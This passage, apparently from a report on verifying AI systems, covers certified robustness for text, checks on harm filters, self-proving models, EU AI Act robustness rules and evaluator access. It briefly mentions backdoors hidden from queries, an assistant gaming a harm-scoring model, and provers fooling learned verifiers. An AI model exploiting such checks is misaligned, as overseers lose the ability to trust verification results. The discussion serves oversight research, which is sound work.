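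Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to changed words. The defender makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each at random instead of adding noise as with pixels, classifies the copies and takes a vote. Suppose a text has 100 words and each copy shows ten. If an attacker changes three words, about 73% of the copies show none of them, so the changes can affect at most 27% of the votes. With two possible labels, the winner is safe if it has more than 77% of the votes. With six changed words it needs almost 98%, and with seven even a unanimous vote is not enough.

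Choosing how many words to hide involves the same trade-off as choosing the noise level for images. Voting also works better for labels than for free text, because two long answers to the same question rarely match word for word.

### Claims that nobody can write down

All of these guarantees use a list of synonyms, a limit on edits or a filter's output as a substitute for meaning. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues argue in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) that guarantees for harm filters are hard to give because "harmful behavior" has no natural specification for text. A small difference in pixel values is a reasonable substitute for "same content" in images, but a small number of edits is not in text, because deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning.

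The 21% figure for GPT-2 shows the same difficulty with outputs. If replacing an input word with a synonym changes the next token from "big" to "large", the change may not be an error. A rule requiring the same token is too strict, and nobody has a formula for all the acceptable alternatives.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) write in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a proof for all inputs is tractable only if a rule describes those inputs, for example a pattern that a simple machine can recognise. Without such a rule, a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text, and for GPT-2 there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens.

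With unlimited computing power, a bank could determine whether any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes its AI assistant output a particular account number. It couldn't determine whether any prompt leads to a harmful answer, because it would have no test for harm. It could use a second model as the test and prove that no answer gets a high harm score. But the proof would only be as reliable a guarantee against harm as the second model's scores, and an assistant trained to pass the test might learn to exploit errors in those scores. One of the two basic difficulties of alignment that Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list is formalising "doing what humans want" in a way that stays stable under optimization.

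Computing power matters more for claims that are already precise. Ladner and Althoff can state their claims in numbers, and they regard extending their layer-by-layer proofs to other models as mainly an engineering task. They may be right for claims of that kind, although the GPT-2 results show that much engineering remains. For open-ended answers, the missing specification is the more basic obstacle, because even a faster verifier needs a specification to check against.

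### Narrower claims

Kezins and colleagues used examples in place of the general idea of harm. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through three filters, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the vector each filter computed just before its final decision. They then drew boxes around these vectors and checked whether the filter would flag every point inside.

The last step of such a filter is a weighted sum, so the check is exact and takes very little time. For each coordinate, the verifier picks the end of the range that gives the lowest score. With weights 2 and −1 and ranges from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 4, the lowest possible score is 2·1 − 4 = −2. If the lowest score is above the threshold, the filter flags every point in the box.

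In every set of boxes they tried, Kezins and colleagues found a point that the filter would let through. They call these points safety holes, but the points are weak evidence that real toxic texts get through. The worst corner of a box takes the worst value of every coordinate at once. If 768 coordinates contribute equally and independently to the score, and the box extends three standard deviations each way, that corner scores 83 standard deviations below the average. Nobody can turn such a vector back into a prompt, so the researchers couldn't check whether any text produces it.

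The boxes also missed many toxic texts. In one test, a single box built from 9,900 examples contained 83% of new toxic texts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm more widely. But the number of coordinates may explain much of the difference. The calculation used above for paraphrases predicts 86% for GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, and 44% for Llama, which has 4,096.

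They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of the probability lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures are averages under a fitted distribution, not worst-case guarantees.

Other narrow claims compare one network with another. To interpret a language model, researchers often replace part of it with a simpler network whose features people can label. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far the simpler network's output can differ from that of the part it replaces when the input changes. Training the simpler network with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would remain among the strongest after a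 change of wording. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* covers claims that an edit to a model removes one skill or preserves another throughout a small region of inputs.

Agarwal and colleagues propose verifying a simpler stand-in for the model, a weighted automaton, which moves between a finite number of states as it reads tokens. Good algorithms exist for checking automata. But the construction starts from a single-layer transformer and needs a table with a row for every short text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, texts of up to two tokens already require about 2.5 billion rows. A separate test uses samples to check whether the model and the automaton produce nearly the same distribution of texts. Rare outputs, including those from a backdoor, can differ between the two without affecting the result.

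In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) estimate robustness statistically instead of proving it, without access to the model's parameters. This scales much better than proof but, like random testing of the bank's loan classifier, measures only average-case robustness.

The bank may get more from proving limits on the system around the model. Suppose its assistant can request money transfers, and an ordinary program refuses any transfer above $500 or to an account that the customer hasn't registered. Engineers can use existing methods for verifying conventional code to prove that the program enforces both rules for every possible request. The proof holds whatever the model writes and doesn't require access to the model's weights. It doesn't show that the customer wanted a permitted transfer, and it doesn't prevent the assistant from giving bad advice.

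### Proving each answer

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan give the example of a patient whose medical file goes into a model with 99% accuracy. The patient wants to know whether this particular diagnosis is correct, which can't be determined from the accuracy figure. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which aim to supply a proof with each answer. A fixed verification program then queries the model and accepts or rejects the answer.

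Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how this can work. Asked about 84 and 30, the model answers 6 and adds the equation

6 = 3·30 − 1·84

The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any common divisor of 30 and 84 must also divide the right-hand side, 6, so none can be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no such equation would exist, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 84 is a multiple of 6.

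The definition treats the two kinds of error differently:

- **Completeness** holds on average. For inputs from the expected distribution, the model gives a correct answer and convinces the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness** holds for every input. Whatever the input, the verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability.

Soundness therefore protects against rare and hostile inputs without requiring a perturbation set. If Snoogle planted a backdoor in a self-proving model, whoever triggered it could cause more rejections, but could get a wrong answer accepted only with the verifier's small error probability. The user must give the verifier the original question, because an accepted answer to an altered question is correct only for the altered one. The verification program must also be correct.

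Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own answers and proofs and receives a reward when the verifier accepts them. Laboratories already use a similar method to train language models on problems with checkable answers. Some later work replaces the verifier with the language model's own judgment, which extends the method to more problems but removes the soundness guarantee.

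Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, consider tasks that are impractical to specify formally, such as checking whether a program does what an English description asks for. They train the verifier as well, using examples with known answers, and suggest that this will scale better than designing verifiers by hand. But a learned verifier is itself a neural network, and a strong prover may find arguments that fool it. Its error rate on the examples doesn't bound its error rate against a new prover, so the remaining problem is to show that the verifier, rather than the model, is robust.

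Whether answers can come with proofs depends on the subject. Mathematics has proof checkers such as Lean and Rocq, and code can have a precise specification, as did the software libraries that Claude wrote proofs about. A diagnosis usually cannot be checked in either way. The bank could ask for a proof that a refusal follows from its written lending rules and the facts in the file, but it could not get a proof that the applicant would have failed to repay.

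## What regulators and outside evaluators may inspect

The bank sees only what Snoogle agrees to show it, but a public authority can have the legal power to demand more. The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives authorities such powers over "high-risk" systems. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so it would cover Snoogle's classifier if Snoogle sold it to a European bank.

### What Article 15 requires

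*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. In the instructions for use, the provider, here Snoogle, must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the level of robustness against which Snoogle tested the system, but the Act explicitly requires metrics only for accuracy. Snoogle might therefore describe its classifier's robustness to the bank without saying how often a small change to an application reverses the decision.

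The Act also uses "robustness" more narrowly than computer scientists do. Its robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests remedies such as backup systems. Hostile inputs and poisoned training data come under cybersecurity, where providers must take measures against them "where appropriate". A mistyped income and a deliberately altered one therefore fall under different paragraphs. A certificate of local robustness would cover both, because the proof doesn't depend on who changed the input or why.

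In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the EU AI Act. Under one new paragraph, products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet certain conditions in that law. Because those requirements cover adversarial examples, a provider might satisfy its duty on them through a general product-security declaration. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the AI Act's provisions on both subjects.

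### Whether the law asks for proof

A formal claim about the loan classifier might state that, for at least 60% of applicants, the decision is correct and no change of up to $500 in the requested amount alters it. This claim specifies the permitted change, its maximum size and the share of inputs. Article 15 specifies none of these and doesn't mention proof, so a provider could comply by testing alone.

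This vagueness is partly unavoidable, because the same article applies to medical devices, recruitment software and credit scoring, and no single perturbation set would suit them all. The article leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission must "encourage".

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test designed with such laws in mind. The auditor chooses a type of attack, a maximum distance, a limit α on the share of inputs on which the attack reverses a correct answer, and a limit ζ on the probability of passing a model that should fail. The model passes if the auditor can show, within that error limit ζ, that the share is below α.

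A real attacker can choose an attack's settings, such as the number of search steps, so the auditor calculates a p-value for each setting. This is the probability of seeing so few successful attacks if the true rate were α. The model passes only if the largest p-value is at most ζ. Suppose α is 10%, ζ is 5% and the auditor uses 1,000 fresh applications. If the most damaging setting reverses 80 correct decisions, an exact binomial calculation gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the model passes. With 90 reversals, the p-value is about 0.16, and the model fails.

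Feng and colleagues argue that such guarantees can help satisfy legal requirements to use state-of-the-art tools. That is plausible for a law worded like Article 15. But the result covers only the type of attack the auditor tried, and another type might reverse most decisions within the same distance. The auditor also has to choose α, and the Act gives no basis for preferring 10% to 1% or 30%.

### Standards that don't exist yet

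The missing numbers could come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The bodies that write the robustness standard may therefore decide, in practice, whether providers have to give formal proofs of robustness.

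The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). When the Parliament's research service updated the timeline in October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. It does not specify how robust a particular model has to be.

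The planned robustness standard, EN 18229-5, is at an early stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a start date of 4 August 2026 for both this standard and a separate accuracy standard. A draft cybersecurity standard is further along. iTeh's *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of January 2027 and states that the standard will include objective criteria for judging whether a measure adequately addresses a vulnerability. Since the Act puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, this draft may matter more to formal verification than the robustness standard.

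In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks, and its second part covers formal methods. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes the scope of that part as how to select, apply and manage these methods to prove robustness properties. This would help Snoogle and the bank agree on a procedure, but a methodology doesn't determine how much robustness is enough. Snoogle could follow one carefully and prove robustness at a radius too small to matter. The standard is also not yet among the Act's harmonised standards, so following it brings no presumption of compliance.

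The delay in writing standards is one reason Article 15 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If Snoogle put its classifier on the market in November 2027, it could keep selling the same model to private banks without ever meeting Article 15.

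### What inspectors may see

The Act gives inspection powers to market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check systems on the market. For systems that banks use in lending, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Some systems also need approval before sale from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess them. The European Commission's *Article 74* and *Annex VII* set out what the authorities and notified bodies, respectively, may see.

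| Material | Market surveillance authority | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Full access, as far as its task requires | Examines it as part of the assessment |
| Training, validation and test data | Full access, as far as its task requires | Full access, as far as its task requires |
| Source code | Only if needed to assess compliance, and if checks based on data and documents have run out or fallen short | Not listed separately |
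| Trained model and its parameters | Not listed | Only if needed to assess compliance, and after every other reasonable method has failed |

In both columns, the inspector must give reasons when asking for the restricted material. A notified body can also demand further tests, or run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory.

This order of access is the reverse of what formal verification needs. A tool such as α,β-CROWN needs the weights and a precise property to check, and doesn't use most of the documentation. Source code is a poor substitute for the weights because it may describe the network's structure without containing the numbers that training produced. It's unclear whether an authority could treat the weights as source code, but it might be able to obtain them under its general powers over products, which Article 74 leaves in place.

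A notified body could argue that the conditions for seeing the parameters are always met. Queries can't rule out errors on untested inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that queries can't reveal a well-hidden backdoor. An assessor who needs a worst-case guarantee therefore needs the parameters. The provider could reasonably reply that Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, not a worst-case guarantee, and that ordinary tests may be enough to show it. The case for access is stronger if the robustness standard turns out to be more demanding.

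This argument wouldn't come up for Snoogle's classifier. The Digital Omnibus states that, among the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. Snoogle would assess its own classifier, and the financial supervisor could inspect it later under Article 74, which doesn't mention parameters. The notified bodies' right to see parameters matters more for regulated products, though some manufacturers of those products can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards that cover all the requirements.

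Access to the training data is broader but still limited. A supervisor could search the bank's loan records for signs of tampering and compare them with the test set, but couldn't tell from the records alone whether Snoogle had trained the delivered model on them. Confirming that would take repeating the training or obtaining a proof of training, and the Act requires neither.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, such as systems from financial institutions. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Office can order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. It can also enter premises, copy records, and bring in outside experts and auditors. If a company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.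 The text doesn't specify whether "access" means querying a system or inspecting its weights. To get source code, the Office must meet the same conditions as a national authority.

### A regulator that tried formal methods

Aviation regulators have looked at formal methods much more directly. In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined a neural network that predicts the remaining useful life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. If the network overestimates this, a worn part may stay in service.

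The project considered two properties suited to formal verification. Stability means that small changes in the readings should change the predicted life only a little. Monotonicity means that if an indicator of wear gets worse and everything else stays the same, the predicted life shouldn't get longer. Engineers can justify both from what they know about the part, without knowing its true remaining life, much as they could specify when ACAS Xu must not advise "clear of conflict". The project concluded that formal methods can support parts of the safety case for such a network, but that scaling them to larger networks remains difficult.

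Article 15 applies to aircraft systems only indirectly. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those rules could therefore be more specific than the Act. They also cover a narrower range of systems, which makes it easier to agree on properties and acceptable margins.

### Access by agreement

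Some frontier developers now give outside evaluators more access than the law requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

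OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements support testing and review rather than formal proof. Employee-like access may let an evaluator question staff and read internal documents, which can reveal problems that a verifier would not check for. It doesn't automatically include the weights, the training data or a complete record of the training run, which a company can restrict even among its own employees. Because access is set by agreement, its scope also depends on what the developer is willing to offer.

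*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With the weights, they can use gradients to search for adversarial examples much more efficiently, examine the model's internal workings, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. With training documents and data, they can work out where to look for problems. The paper is about testing, but its argument applies even more strongly to formal verification, because some attacks work without the weights but verification usually doesn't.

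Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and training methods and data may be valuable trade secrets. Each additional person with access also gives an attacker another route to this material. The Act reflects part of this concern by making a notified body's access to parameters subject to trade secret and intellectual property law.

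Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these risks, such as letting auditors work on the developer's premises or giving them an interface that allows deeper tests without releasing the weights. A verifier could run under the same conditions. The auditor would choose the inputs and the property, the developer would run the verifier on its own computers, and the auditor would receive only the result. The auditor would still have to check that the computers ran the right program on the right model. Zero-knowledge proofs such as PANDA's could replace some of that checking for small networks, but not yet for the models that METR's staff examined at Anthropic.
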